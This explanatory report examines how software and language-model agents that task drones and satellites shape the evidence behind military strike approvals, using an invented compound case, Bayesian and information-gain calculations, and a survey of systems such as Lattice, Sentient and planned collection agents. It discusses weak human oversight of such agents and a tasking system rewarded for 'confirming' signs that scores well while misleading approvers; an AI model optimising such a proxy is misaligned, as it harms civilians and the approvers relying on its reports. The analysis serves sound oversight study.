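# How AI-directed sensor tasking shapes the evidence behind strike approvals

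## How intelligence collection leads to a strike decision

Before a commander approves a strike, intelligence staff have to show what the target is. Most of their evidence comes from sensors: cameras on drones and satellites, radars, and receivers that pick up radio and telephone traffic. Even a rich military can cover only a small part of the ground for a small part of the day, so somebody has to decide where each sensor goes, when, and what its operators look for. Armed forces call this collection management. Staff officers used to do all of it by hand, but software now makes some of the choices. Those choices limit what the approver (the person with authority to order or permit the strike) can know, because the approver judges from a file that other people put together.

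An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. A walled compound with a house, a long shed and a yard stands on the edge of a market town. An armed group has been firing rockets at a port, and the commander of the defending force asks where the group stores its rockets. One intercepted phone call placed a member of the group near the compound at 11 p.m., but nobody on the commander's staff knows what is in the shed.

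### From a question to an order

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists the six categories of intelligence work in US joint doctrine: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. All six go on at once throughout an operation. Planners start by breaking a commander's broad question into narrower ones that a sensor could help to answer. In an example from the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023), a question about the state of an enemy's air defences leads to one about where a particular missile battery is now. In the invented case, "where are the rockets?" becomes "do trucks able to carry rockets enter this compound at night?" The commander's question is an intelligence requirement, while the question about trucks is a collection requirement, which is something a commander or analyst wants intelligence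 to answer, put narrowly enough in place and time for a sensor to work on.

Doctrine then divides collection management into collection requirements management, which determines what the force will collect, and collection operations management, which determines how. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), which builds on NATO doctrine, makes the distinction in those terms, and the US Air Force makes the same one. In the American system, different people often do the two jobs. The regional headquarters, or a joint commander under it, usually controls the requirements. The air commander, whose staff know the aircraft and their daily schedules, tends to control collection operations. The officer who decides that the compound should be watched may therefore never speak to the one who chooses the drone and the time.

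When the request about the compound arrives, the requirements staff first check that the requester is entitled to ask and that existing or planned collection will not already answer it. They send it back if it is too vague, because a usable requirement has limits in time and place and a clear outcome. Then they rank it against all the other requests according to the commander's priorities, and assign sensors down the list until no sensors are left.

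Requests for intelligence collection always exceed the capacity to meet them. The UK Ministry of Defence tells collection managers to expect this and to set a threshold below which requests go unmet. Part of the reason is that there are too few aircraft. The US Air Force classes most of its intelligence aircraft as "high demand, low density", and commands around the world compete for them. Limited endurance reduces the supply further, since a drone that can stay on task for twelve hours has to fly two missions to cover one place for a day. The number of people who can screen the footage is also limited. Buying more sensors would not end the shortage, because demand grows with supply. For example, an analyst who learns that trucks enter a compound then wants to know where they came from.

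Suppose that requests for the coming day add up to 70 hours of drone time and the headquarters can fly only 24. The compound gets four hours, from ten at night to two in the morning, because the telephone call came at eleven. A look is one observation by one sensor, whether or not it finds anything, and every look at the compound is one that another requester does not get. Staff can carry a refused request into the next planning cycle, pass it to a higher headquarters, or attach it to a flight already passing nearby, though the crew may not get to it. Commanders do not try to divide drone time equally. British doctrine advises massing sensors at decisive places and moments instead, which gives commanders a much fuller picture of some places than of others.

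The ranked and resourced list then goes to operations planners, who choose an aircraft, a sensor and a flight path to suit the weather, the terrain and the air defences. They then issue a tasking, which is an order for a particular sensor to observe or listen at a given place and time. Staff can still change the order during the flight. If a patrol comes under fire, for example, they can divert the drone from the compound, usually by messaging its controllers on a secure chat channel. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to record such decisions and to add fuller detail afterwards where possible.

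### What drones, satellites and intercepts can show

A drone can circle a compound for hours and film it without a break. Its crew can count trucks, time them and follow one down the road. But a camera zoomed in on the compound's gate does not cover the fields behind its shed, and a crew that follows a truck loses sight of the compound. British doctrine grades what an operator can get from a sensor in four steps: detect (something is there), recognise (a motor vehicle), classify (a car) and identify (a specific make and model). Even at the fourth step, the camera does not show a load under a tarpaulin or the inside of a shed.

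Imaging satellites can photograph places where air defences would shoot a drone down. A satellite in low orbit is overhead for only minutes, and the next useful pass may be hours away. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from reflected radio pulses, works at night and through cloud, and suits stationary objects. Satellite images could show, for example, that a shed went up last spring and that its yard has been full of vehicles on several mornings, but they would provide little evidence of who drives the vehicles or why.

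Intercept assets collect radio and telephone signals. They can locate a transmitter, connect one caller to another, and occasionally pick up someone talking about what is in the shed. They miss people who leave their phones at home. A caller's estimated position may be off by more than the width of the compound, and a linguist can work through only one conversation at a time. In the United States, the National Security Agency keeps authority over the strategic intercept systems, and a regional commander who wants to direct intercept platforms may have to request temporary authority.

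Because each type leaves so much out, staff combine them. Tipping and cueing means using one sensor's report to send another sensor to the same place. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a tip as a broadcast that nobody has to act on, and a cue as a direction to a second sensor, normally under an arrangement made before the mission. Its example begins with possible enemy radio activity in an area. Long-range imagery then shows whether anyone is there, airborne radar tracks movement out of the area, and a drone with a video camera goes to identify what is moving. This method saves a lot of flying, but it sends the later, better sensors only to places where an earlier one reported something. The compound is under observation only because a man made a single telephone call there.

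Analysts want the pattern of life for a place like this, meaning the ordinary routine of a person or site, including who comes and goes, when, and what changes from day to day. To establish it, they need repeated observations at different hours. Sensors observe the compound during the same four hours on three successive nights, which covers 12 of 72 hours, all in darkness.

### From footage to an approval

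Processing turns raw sensor data into a usable form, and exploitation identifies and describes what the data shows. On each of the three nights, the screeners log two trucks entering the yard and leaving loaded, but not the crates stacked beside the gate, because the requirement concerned trucks. Such losses are common. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, most platforms collect more material that nobody specifically requested than material that somebody did, and under the traditional way of working most data goes unused or gets deleted. The ministry now prefers a method that gives analysts all the processed data before anyone decides what is relevant. Analysts using that method would have the images of the crates, but they would still have no footage of an afternoon when no aircraft was there.

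Analysts then combine the video and the telephone call and begin a target package, the file of evidence and assessments for the approver. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, published in November 2021, calls it an electronic target folder. Its basic entries are the target's identity, location, function, significance and description. Analysts can establish the compound's location in a few minutes with a map, but their assessment of its function, whether the shed is a rocket store, depends on one call and six truck visits. NATO planners expect targets close to civilian buildings to need more time and more collection than obvious military ones, so 12 hours is a short time to collect evidence on the compound.

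Intelligence staff then check the accuracy of the target intelligence, a step called quality control. Operations staff next lead validation, in which a board meets with a legal adviser present, chaired by the commander or a delegate. The board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. A target that passes goes on a list. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and the commander sets priorities. When time is short, staff compress these steps into the current day's operations.

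The final decision belongs to the person who holds what NATO calls target engagement authority, whom this report calls the approver. Under NATO's definition, positive identification gives "reasonable certainty" that an object is a valid military objective, in both function and location. The approver also has legal duties to verify the target and take precautions. On the fourth day, the approver permits the strike on the compound after reviewing a file that contains a call from a known member of the group, clear video of trucks loading at night, and an assessment that the shed probably holds rockets.

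### Collection bias and two other faults

Suppose the shed is a vegetable packing house. Farmers deliver to it all day, and trucks load at night to reach the city market by dawn. Everything in the file is true, since trucks did load between ten and two and the analysts identified the caller correctly. The file is still misleading because all the video comes from the hours when a packing house and a rocket store look alike.

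This is collection bias, a difference between the evidence and the facts caused by where and when sensors looked and what they looked for. More footage does not necessarily reduce it. A fourth night over the compound would add two more trucks and make the file look stronger. The bias can also point away from a strike. If the shed did hold rockets under a working vegetable business, a drone that came only by day would have filmed farmers.

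Collection bias differs from an error of sensing or classification. If recognition software had labelled bundles of irrigation pipe as rocket tubes, the evidence would have been wrong about something the camera recorded, and a sharper image or a better classifier might have corrected it. Neither can show what happened during an hour when no camera was present. Collection bias also differs from an error of judgement on a complete record. If an analyst had film of the compound at all hours, including the farmers, and still concluded that it was a rocket store, the analyst would have reasoned badly from good evidence, and a second analyst could review the same film and object.

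In practice, faults in collection and analysis can combine. An analyst who knows that the drone flew only at night can allow for that gap in collection, but forgetting it adds a mistake of judgement. The two kinds of fault still need different remedies and are not equally likely to be noticed. Under NATO's definitions, quality control and validation concern the accuracy of the intelligence and the credibility of its sources. The file on the compound would do well on both, even though the drone flew only at night.

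### How evidence changes a probability

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it measures how much a given look should change that probability. The calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose that of every ten compounds the staff has noticed through a telephone call like this one, one has turned out to be military and nine civilian. Before the drone flies, the prior odds that the compound is military are therefore 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

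The drone then films trucks loading at night. What matters is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that observation is if the target is military than if it is civilian. Suppose that a drone would find night loading at 50% of rocket stores and at 5% of civilian compounds. The ratio is 50 divided by 5, or 10, and the rule is a multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 10 = 10/9

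Odds of 10 to 9 are a probability of about 53%, and counting compounds gives the same result. Of 1,000 such compounds, 100 are military, and 50 of those show night loading. The other 900 are civilian, and 45 of those show it. The staff would therefore find 95 compounds with night loading, of which 50, or 53%, are military. Night loading is ten times as likely at a rocket store as at a civilian compound, but the approver still has only roughly even odds because civilian compounds are nine times as common.

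Seeing trucks load on a second and third night adds little evidence about what the compound is. A vegetable dealer who loads on Monday night will load on Tuesday night too, so after the first night the likelihood ratio for another night of loading is close to 1, and the probability stays near 53% however many nights the drone comes back. Multiplying the odds by 10 for each later night would give 100 to 9 and then 1,000 to 9, or 92% and 99%, but this is valid only if, once it is known what the compound is, one night's result doesn't help predict the next.

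One afternoon drone flight could have substantially changed the approver's estimate, but nobody ordered it, and the probability that the compound was military stayed at 53%. Suppose that, among compounds with night loading, a drone would film farmers making daytime deliveries at 60% of the civilian ones and at 6% of the military ones, where a business might serve as cover. If the farmers appeared, the likelihood ratio would be one tenth and the probability would fall to 10%. If they did not, the ratio would be 94 divided by 40, or about 2.35, and the probability would rise to 72%.

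## Deciding how much of the tasking to hand to software

In the invented case, people made every choice about where the drone flew, and none of them sent it over the compound in the afternoon. Software might have filled that gap, or it might have sent the drone back every night as the staff did. The result depends largely on whether the staff let the software set only the flight times or also choose which questions the flights should answer.

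### Three degrees of delegation

A scheduler assigns sensors to requests that people have written. Each request specifies a place, a time window, a type of sensor and a priority. The scheduler searches for a timetable that meets as many high-priority requests as possible within each sensor's limits, such as a drone's endurance or the speed at which a satellite can turn. For the compound, an analyst would enter "video, 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., three nights", and the scheduler would find a drone. It would not suggest watching the compound in the afternoon if nobody had requested that. It still affects the evidence because it determines which requests go unmet.

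With automatic tip and cue, staff write a rule in advance instead of requesting each look. A rule might say, for example, that a call from a listed phone sends the nearest camera drone to the caller's position for twenty minutes. After such a call, the software checks whether a drone can get there and orders it to go. Staff choose the kind of event that triggers a look, but they may not learn of a particular look until it is over. At the compound, this rule would have put a drone above the yard soon after the eleven o'clock call and after every later one. If the caller used his phone only at night, all the video would again come from the night.

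A tasking agent starts from a goal, such as finding where the group stores its rockets. It is often a language model connected to databases, maps, a scheduler and other programs. The model lists observations that would distinguish a rocket store from other buildings, searches the archive for any that sensors have already made, and writes collection requirements for the rest. It sends these to the scheduler, reads the results and writes new requirements based on them, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. The agent therefore does the requirements work that doctrine gives to staff officers. It could propose the afternoon flight without being asked. It could also treat night loading as the distinguishing sign of a rocket store and order ten more nights of video, and no person would have written either the question or the order.

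### Systems in use

Anduril, an American defence company, sells Lattice, a program that connects sensors, drones and weapons so that one operator can direct many of them. Earlier versions run on US Border Patrol surveillance towers. Defense Daily reported that Anduril won a contract worth nearly $1 billion in 2022 to integrate counter-drone systems for US Special Operations Command. According to Janes, Lattice links towers, ground sensors and small drones in a British project to protect military sites. It detects, classifies and tracks intruders automatically, then alerts operators and offers them options. This comes close to automatic tip and cue, because tracking an intruder from one sensor's field of view into another's can mean directing the second sensor.

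Lattice can also take on more of the tasking decisions. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit selected it for Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of autonomous systems. According to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024), an operator would be able to give a whole team of machines a mission such as searching an area or tracking a target. The product profile in Built In's *Lattice Solutions* says the software turns "operator intent into executable tasks". That is marketing language, but an area search does shift a real decision to the software. The operator draws the boundary, and the software can choose which fields a camera covers first and which it reaches late. Lattice also has a role in firing weapons. The US Army chose it for counter-drone fire control in November 2025, according to the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for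 Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025).

According to Anduril's developer guide *Tasks overview*, every task carries a record of the operator or program that created it and of whoever last changed it, so a supervisor can trace an order back to its origin. Lattice, Anduril's software, sends the task to a robot, a team or a person, who reports progress until the task ends as done or not done. None of the required fields records sensor observations that the software considered but did not order.

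The US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates the country's spy satellites, has worked for more than a decade on a system called Sentient. In talking points from September 2016, the NRO (2019) listed four functions for the system: taking in data, making sense of it and identifying what additional information is needed, coordinating sensors to fill those gaps ("orchestrated collection"), and providing an interface with people. The NRO wanted tasking to run at machine speed while analysts stayed involved throughout.

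A program that works out for itself what information it lacks would be a tasking agent. The NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), the longer of two documents describing Sentient, suggests something more limited, an automated tipping and cueing system. Preparation starts with documenting which signs of an activity a sensor could detect and which sensors might suit, and the result becomes a "mission thread". The NRO offered analysts training in developing these threads, so people apparently wrote at least some of the questions in advance. Analysts also had a display intended to help them understand the automated decisions. The NRO redacted parts of both documents, and the remaining text does not show how often a person approved an observation before a satellite made it.

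The NRO described Sentient as research and development, but its customers could open accounts, monitor alerts and retrieve the images it had collected. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, reported that documents released in 2022 show Sentient can detect unidentified flying objects, which suggests that it was handling real sensor data. Some analysts have evidently used Sentient, but the share of today's satellite tasking that goes through it is not public.

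The NRO's recent statements are no more specific. In *Vigilance Without Delay*, a speech from April, the agency's principal deputy director, William Adkins (2026), said that AI already allows "adaptive tasking" of its satellites. A month later, Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) listed satellite tasking among the work for which the agency increasingly uses AI models. Neither account explains how the tasking adapts, so the system could be a better scheduler or something closer to an agent.

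### Demonstrations in orbit

On 16 April 2026, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, interpreted pictures aboard a satellite in the first publicly reported test of its kind. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital ran the model, Google's Gemma 3, on the satellite YAM-9. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), by Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, describes how it classified each scene, wrote a description of it and answered operators' questions. To make a satellite recognise something new, engineers used to write command sequences, revalidate the onboard software and upload it again. With NAVI-Orbital, ScienceAlert reported, they edit a prompt in ordinary English and send that.

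The researchers call this re-tasking, but the term has a narrower meaning here than in collection management. A new prompt changes what the software looks for in an image, but the published results do not show the model choosing where or when to point the camera. The results are also preliminary. In ground tests, the model sorted 7,960 images into categories such as beach and residential area with 88.16% accuracy, but the team had made only two live captures in orbit when ScienceAlert reported on the test. The team had not tried hostile prompts, and presented the work as proof of feasibility rather than robustness.

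Loft Orbital wants to go further. In *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (Fernholz, 2026), its head of AI, Paul Lasserre, said a user could ask satellites to monitor a border and report anything suspicious. He estimated that real-time coverage of the whole Earth would take 50 to 100 satellites like YAM-9; the company operates 12 spacecraft. Reporting only suspicious scenes would greatly reduce transmission, but analysts would not receive ordinary scenes, which at the compound would probably include a picture of farmers unloading vegetables.

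Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* describes a pair of small NRO satellites, launched in early 2025 as BIG IMPACT 2, that tested AI applications in orbit. The agency's director, Chris Scolese, told the outlet and others at a conference that Big Impact satellites "can make decisions", but did not specify which decisions.

### Plans for tasking agents

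Human operators have traditionally controlled each NRO satellite separately. Scolese wants users to be able to question the whole constellation in plain English, for example about how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. Software would work out which sensors to turn, at what angles and times, and combine the results into one report. In this example a person still supplies the question, and much of the software's work is translation and scheduling, but the software also has to decide what counts as an adequate answer.

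Scolese (2026) described a larger step in a May 2026 speech, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*. He said the NRO was already fielding a framework through which language-model agents can coordinate actions across its systems and search its data. In the future, "collection agents" will help to monitor "key information gaps" and drive collection for urgent military priorities. Such an agent needs some account of what is missing, and for the compound, that account might or might not include daylight coverage.

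The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to US commanders and defence officials, has a similar ambition at an earlier stage. In August 2026 its AI chief, Major General Robert Kinney, asked a conference audience to imagine a collection management agent at a regional headquarters communicating with agents for operations, planning and logistics, and potentially with "fires agents" ("fires" is the military term for attacks with weapons). DefenseScoop's *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations* reported that the agency was spending 90 days building a shared AI platform, and that Kinney expected links between agents to be one focus of the next two to five years. Such links could save officers a lot of messages, but they could also mean that two programs determine which evidence a target package needs before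 any officer has considered the question.

Airbus wrote in June 2026 that it had defined around 90 specialised military agents, including a tasking agent that triggers drones or satellites to gather more information. The company is still developing the framework that would choose which agents to combine for each problem. It hopes the framework will prevent hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) and make results traceable. The article reports no test of the tasking agent.

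The Pentagon's Agent Network is nearer to use, but it may not task sensors. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and Lumbra are supplying the technology. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own, and its announcement does not mention directing drones or satellites. As described, the agents work with data that people and other programs have already collected.

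Several specialists doubt that language models should control such work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, argues that a model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and makes things up when a task needs more. Scheduling requests across hundreds of moving satellites may need more, but an agent can pass that task to a conventional scheduler and check the resulting timetable. No comparable program can confirm that the agent chose the right question. *StarMind* (2026), a paper on computing in orbit, proposes that language models turn requests into sensing plans but remain "verifiable decision-support components rather than unconstrained controllers". That limit may be hard to maintain as the number of agents grows. A defence intelligence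 security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Nearly all the public detail concerns cameras. Sentient combines several types of intelligence, but another declassified summary (NRO, 2019) specifically mentions better tasking methods only for imaging satellites. According to Aviation Week's *NRO Awards Operational Commercial RF Contract To HawkEye 360*, the agency has hired HawkEye 360 to help bring commercial radio-frequency collection into operational use. The hire doesn't reveal who or what chooses the frequencies and places, so outsiders cannot tell whether software already decides which phones and radios a military listens to. This matters because an intercept is often the tip that brings in the cameras, as it did at the compound.

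### The case for delegation

The NRO has launched more than 200 satellites in a few years, and it expects the growing constellation to exceed what human operators can manage (NRO, 2026). Adkins said that the NRO's new network of smaller satellites made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. If each collection were a separate decision, 23 people working eight-hour shifts could give each one ten minutes. The count alone therefore does not rule out human control, but the decisions depend on one another. A satellite that turns towards a port cannot photograph the compound on the same pass, and rescheduling one collection may disrupt dozens of others. Software can compare far more combinations than a team of planners can.

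Speed matters most when a target moves. A rocket launcher may leave its hiding place, fire and drive away before staff have decided which drone to divert. ClearanceJobs' *Fail Faster, Deliver Sooner* (2026) reports that the NRO is working towards delivering some intelligence in as little as 10 seconds. The US military's deliberate planning of daily flights still follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that AI could let planners revisit it. CSET describes a demonstration in which a US Army corps using Palantir's Maven Smart System did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison covers targeting rather than collection, so it doesn't show how many collection managers software might replace. CSET also found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is in individual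 units' slides and spreadsheets.

For the approver, the best argument for handing tasking to software is wider coverage. Staff with 24 hours of drone time concentrate on the hours they already suspect. Software could keep a list of thousands of places, detect that nobody has filmed the compound by day, and add short looks to flights passing nearby. Twelve ten-minute looks, spread evenly around the clock, would take two hours of camera time, half what the compound received on a single night. Several would fall in daylight, when farmers deliver. A small staff would struggle to arrange that for every suspected site.

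Whether a system uses its capacity this way depends on what its designers reward, and ordinary testing might not reveal a system that doesn't. Scolese said that engineers can easily check that a tasking algorithm meets its requirements and delivers the expected output, but that it is still hard to prove a solution is optimal. A tasking system that filmed the compound from ten until two, as requested, would pass a check of its requirements.

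### Whether collection is reversible

Kinney said that commanders supervising agents can accept more risk in some areas of work and have a human "on the loop", which usually means that software acts while a person watches and can intervene. For less reversible work, such as fires, he said they should always keep a human "in the loop", so that the action waits for a person's approval. DefenseScoop's account does not record which approach he would use for collection.

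Most people would probably call collection reversible. A drone sent to the wrong field destroys nothing and its crew can turn it round, and a satellite will pass again. This view is sound for lasting features, such as a shed or a road, that will still be there next week. If a person had to approve every look, the military would lose much of the speed it wanted from software.

An event, by contrast, cannot be filmed after it has happened. If a truck delivered long crates at three o'clock on Tuesday, a flight on Wednesday cannot record the delivery. Analysts can sometimes go back to old recordings, but only if a sensor was recording in the right place and somebody kept the data. A satellite that analyzes its images in orbit and discards those its software rates as uninteresting would reduce what analysts can recover. They also cannot recover what a drone missed while it was in the wrong place.

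Missing the farmers' deliveries can seem reversible at first, because they happen every day and a drone that misses them on Tuesday can film them on Wednesday. But the approver permits the strike on the fourth day. Once the strike destroys the packing house, a gap in the evidence that one more flight could have closed becomes permanent. Missing an afternoon of deliveries is therefore a minor fault if the strike is a month away, but a serious one if it is the next day. Without the strike schedule, neither the collection agent nor its supervisor can tell which situation they are in.

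On-the-loop supervision is also poor at catching omissions. A person watching a tasking agent can cancel a bad flight that it orders, but if the agent never proposes an afternoon flight, the supervisor has no order to question. Supervisors would have to think of the missing flight themselves, which is the work the military delegated to the agent.

The rule would fit collection better if commanders applied it more strictly the closer the collection is to a strike. Software could search wide areas with a human on the loop, because a missed field can be searched later. Once a place enters a target package, a person could approve the whole collection plan, including the questions it omits and the hours it leaves unobserved, without approving each look. The software could still choose aircraft and flight paths at full speed.

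This would take time in a large campaign. CSET cites a March 2026 video briefing by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. The video's title gives the number of targets struck in Iran as 5,500. Spending half an hour on the collection plan for each would take 2,750 hours, or about 344 eight-hour shifts. Commanders could shorten that by grouping similar targets or by exempting those that are plainly military, such as a launcher that is firing, but a less clear target, such as a shed on the edge of a market town, would still need the half hour.

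## Choosing what to look for and where

No sensor can directly show whether the compound is a rocket store, because any rockets in it are under a roof. The officer or tasking agent who writes the collection plan has to work out how a rocket store would look or sound from outside, and then send sensors to check for those signs. A poor choice of signs can spoil the evidence even if the drone flies at the right hours.

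### From a question to a list of signs

A careful planner starts with the explanations that could fit the site. The compound might be a rocket store, a packing house, or a packing house with rockets at the back of the shed. Each explanation implies signs that a sensor could detect. A rocket store probably needs guards. A packing house receives deliveries from farmers, and if a family runs it, children may turn up after school. The planner then notes when each sign would appear and what could detect it. A drone can film guards at any hour but children only in the afternoon, and detecting a call to a vegetable buyer would require an intercept.

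The last step, which is easy to skip, is to estimate how often a sensor would find each sign at a military compound and how often at a civilian one. Guards are common at rocket stores, but many businesses in a town at war hire them too, so guards are weaker evidence of a rocket store than they seem. Without both estimates, the planner cannot calculate a likelihood ratio and so cannot tell whether the sign is worth looking for.

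Software that accepts requests in ordinary language usually does a simpler job. *Autonomous Federation of Earth Observation Constellations*, by De Lussy, Derrien and colleagues, describes DOMINO-E, a system that shares large imaging requests among several groups of satellites. Its virtual assistant picks out the places, dates and sensor constraints in a request, such as one to monitor China's Sichuan region for 48 hours, and passes on a technical order. The team's test scenario was a flood, where images of the whole area are most of what the user needs. The same kind of request for the compound would produce images, but no one would have decided which details in them would distinguish a rocket store from a packing house. A tasking agent would have to decide that itself.

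### Ranking the possible looks

Each sign on the list comes with a place, a time and a sensor, which together define a candidate look. There are usually more candidate looks than the sensors can make, so software ranks them using an objective, a number it tries to maximize.

One common objective is priority-weighted coverage. The software adds up the priorities of the requests it satisfies, often multiplying each by the expected quality of the image:

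value of a schedule = sum of (priority × quality) over all looks taken

Suppose the compound has priority 8, but a satellite could see it only at a steep angle, which lowers the quality to 0.5. Photographing it would add 4 to the total. A clear view of a bridge with priority 5 would add 5, so the satellite photographs the bridge if it cannot photograph both. The priority comes from the commander's list, and the quality depends on the sensor and the viewing angle. The formula doesn't account for what staff would learn, so a request for a fourth night of video can outrank a request for a first afternoon of video.

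Another objective is the probability of detection. When a drone searches open country for a launcher, the software multiplies the chance that the launcher is in a given place by the chance that the camera would detect it there, and adds up the results for all the places in view. When the place is already under suspicion and the drone is looking for a sign, the corresponding number is the overall chance of a sighting:

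P(sighting) = P(military) × P(sighting if military) + P(civilian) × P(sighting if civilian)

This works well for finding a missing launcher. At a compound that staff have already found, it favours signs that are common everywhere.

Expected information gain measures how much a look should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If p is the probability that the compound is military, then:

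H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when staff are certain either way. The gain from a look is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

gain = H(now) − [P(sighting) × H(after a sighting) + P(no sighting) × H(after no sighting)]

Staff can calculate the gain before the drone takes off, because the formula uses only the chance of each result. The gain is zero if a sign is equally common at military and civilian compounds.

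### What published systems optimise

In *Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Models*, Caleiras, Nascimento and Moniz (2026) reviewed three decades of published work on satellite scheduling and found that the most common approach is to maximise total "profit". In the simplest version, an image's profit is the priority the customer gives it. A more realistic version multiplies this priority by image quality.

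In *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep this objective but let a language model write the rule for scoring candidate looks. The model receives a summary of the tasks, the viewing windows and the satellites' resources. A conventional program then uses the rule to build many schedules, favouring choices that did well in earlier ones. Twice during the search, the model may propose a correction, which the program adopts only if it produces better schedules in paired trials. In six simulated scenarios, with three satellites and 50 to 200 imaging tasks, the method scored 4.3% to 9.6% higher than the best of five other algorithms. For a given number of tasks, the advantage was larger when more of them competed for the same windows. The tasks' priorities were random numbers from 1 to 10, which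 is reasonable for testing a scheduler, but the results therefore show how efficiently the program fills requests, not whether the requests were worth making.

Other schedulers add further goals. In *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2026), an operator can change a set of weights so that the same program favours total gain, lower energy use or an even workload among satellites. Changing the weights can therefore drop a request that would otherwise have gone through. DOMINO-E's goals, in order, are to minimise the time needed to cover an area, group neighbouring images and avoid waste. The objective in *Scheduling Agile Earth Observation Satellites with Onboard Processing and Real-Time Monitoring* (2025) rewards sharp images and places that no satellite has seen recently. This should spread looks more widely, but it would not necessarily help at the compound,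 because filming the yard at two in the morning would lower the value of filming it at two in the afternoon, even though nobody had ever seen the place by day.

Information gain is more common in sensor management, the study of how to control sensors in response to what they have already found. *Information Theoretic Approaches to Sensor Management* (Hero and Kreucher, 2008) calls it a "folk theorem" of the field that an algorithm should schedule the sensors that extract the best information. *Sensor management* (Hero and Cochran, 2011) explains that a measurement's value depends on its purpose, but engineers often use information gain as a stand-in because designing a separate measure for every question is hard. For example, the best chemical test for whether a substance is explosive may be a poor test for which explosive it is. Using information gain for both gives up some precision for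 simplicity and robustness.

In *Multi-UAV Active Sensing with Information Gain-based Planning and Belief Fusion* (2026), a drone can move in six directions or hover, and it takes the action with the highest expected information gain over the next step. It observes more accurately when flying low but covers more ground when flying high, so the best height is in between. *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (2026) combines detection probability with expected information, and lowers the priority of an object once its position is well known.

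In *VISTA*, Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide which satellites and pieces of debris a network of sensors should observe. In a large simulation, the software left 97.5% less uncertainty after five hours than the best classical method. They warn that a policy based only on immediate value may favour attractive nearby targets and neglect objects that are harder to observe. VISTA is meant to avoid this by planning further ahead.

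VISTA's results are strong, but the uncertainty it reduces is about where objects are and how they are moving, as in much of the field. Staff already know the compound's position to within a few metres, and the approver needs to know what it is for. A program that stops looking once it has a precise location would stop too early. Designers who want to use information gain for a strike decision have to calculate it for uncertainty about the target's function.

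### Two looks at the compound

The night video left the approver with roughly even odds that the compound was a rocket store. Suppose the probability is 50% and the staff have time for one more look. In look A, a drone checks for armed men at the gate. It would see them at 90% of military compounds and at 70% of civilian ones, because many businesses have guards. In look B, the drone checks for children arriving in the afternoon. It would see them at 5% of military compounds and 60% of civilian ones.

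| | Look A: armed men | Look B: children arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sighting if military | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of a sighting if civilian | 70% | 60% |
| Overall chance of a sighting | 80% | 32.5% |
| Probability of military after a sighting | 56% | 8% |
| Probability of military after no sighting | 25% | 70% |
| Expected information gain | 0.05 bits | 0.28 bits |

A system rewarded for confirming signs picks look A, because 80% is higher than look B's 32.5%. It also picks A if its designers count only sightings at compounds that really are military, since those sightings occur in 45% of cases for A and 2.5% for B. Of 1,000 suspected compounds, 500 are military and 500 are civilian. Look A would show armed men at 450 of the military compounds and 350 of the civilian ones. It would therefore "confirm" the suspicion at 800 compounds, but raise the probability that each is military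 only from 50% to 56%. The system would have a high success rate by its own measure, and the files on 350 civilian compounds would contain accurate reports of armed men.

A system that maximises information gain picks look B. Entropy starts at 1 bit. It falls to 0.39 bits if the drone films children and to 0.88 if it does not, so the expected gain is:

1 − (0.325 × 0.39 + 0.675 × 0.88) = 0.28 bits

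That is about six times the gain from look A. If staff cared only about information per hour of flying, they could spend up to six times as long waiting for the children as filming the gate and still learn more per hour. Look A has some value, because seeing no armed men at the gate would cut the probability to 25%, but this happens only one time in five.

The percentages are invented, and a real staff would often have to guess them, but the ranking can hold despite large errors. Look B remains the better choice until the share of military compounds where children arrive reaches nearly 35%, seven times the assumed figure. Staff also need to estimate the right quantity. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi, 2025) describes a simulation for the Swedish Defence Research Agency of a reconnaissance drone that maps both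 sightings and failures to see anything. In the model, a sensor that detects 90% of targets also reports a target in 10% of the places that have none. Those figures describe sensor errors, whereas the 70% in look A would stay the same with a better camera, because the camera correctly shows armed men who are guarding a civilian business.

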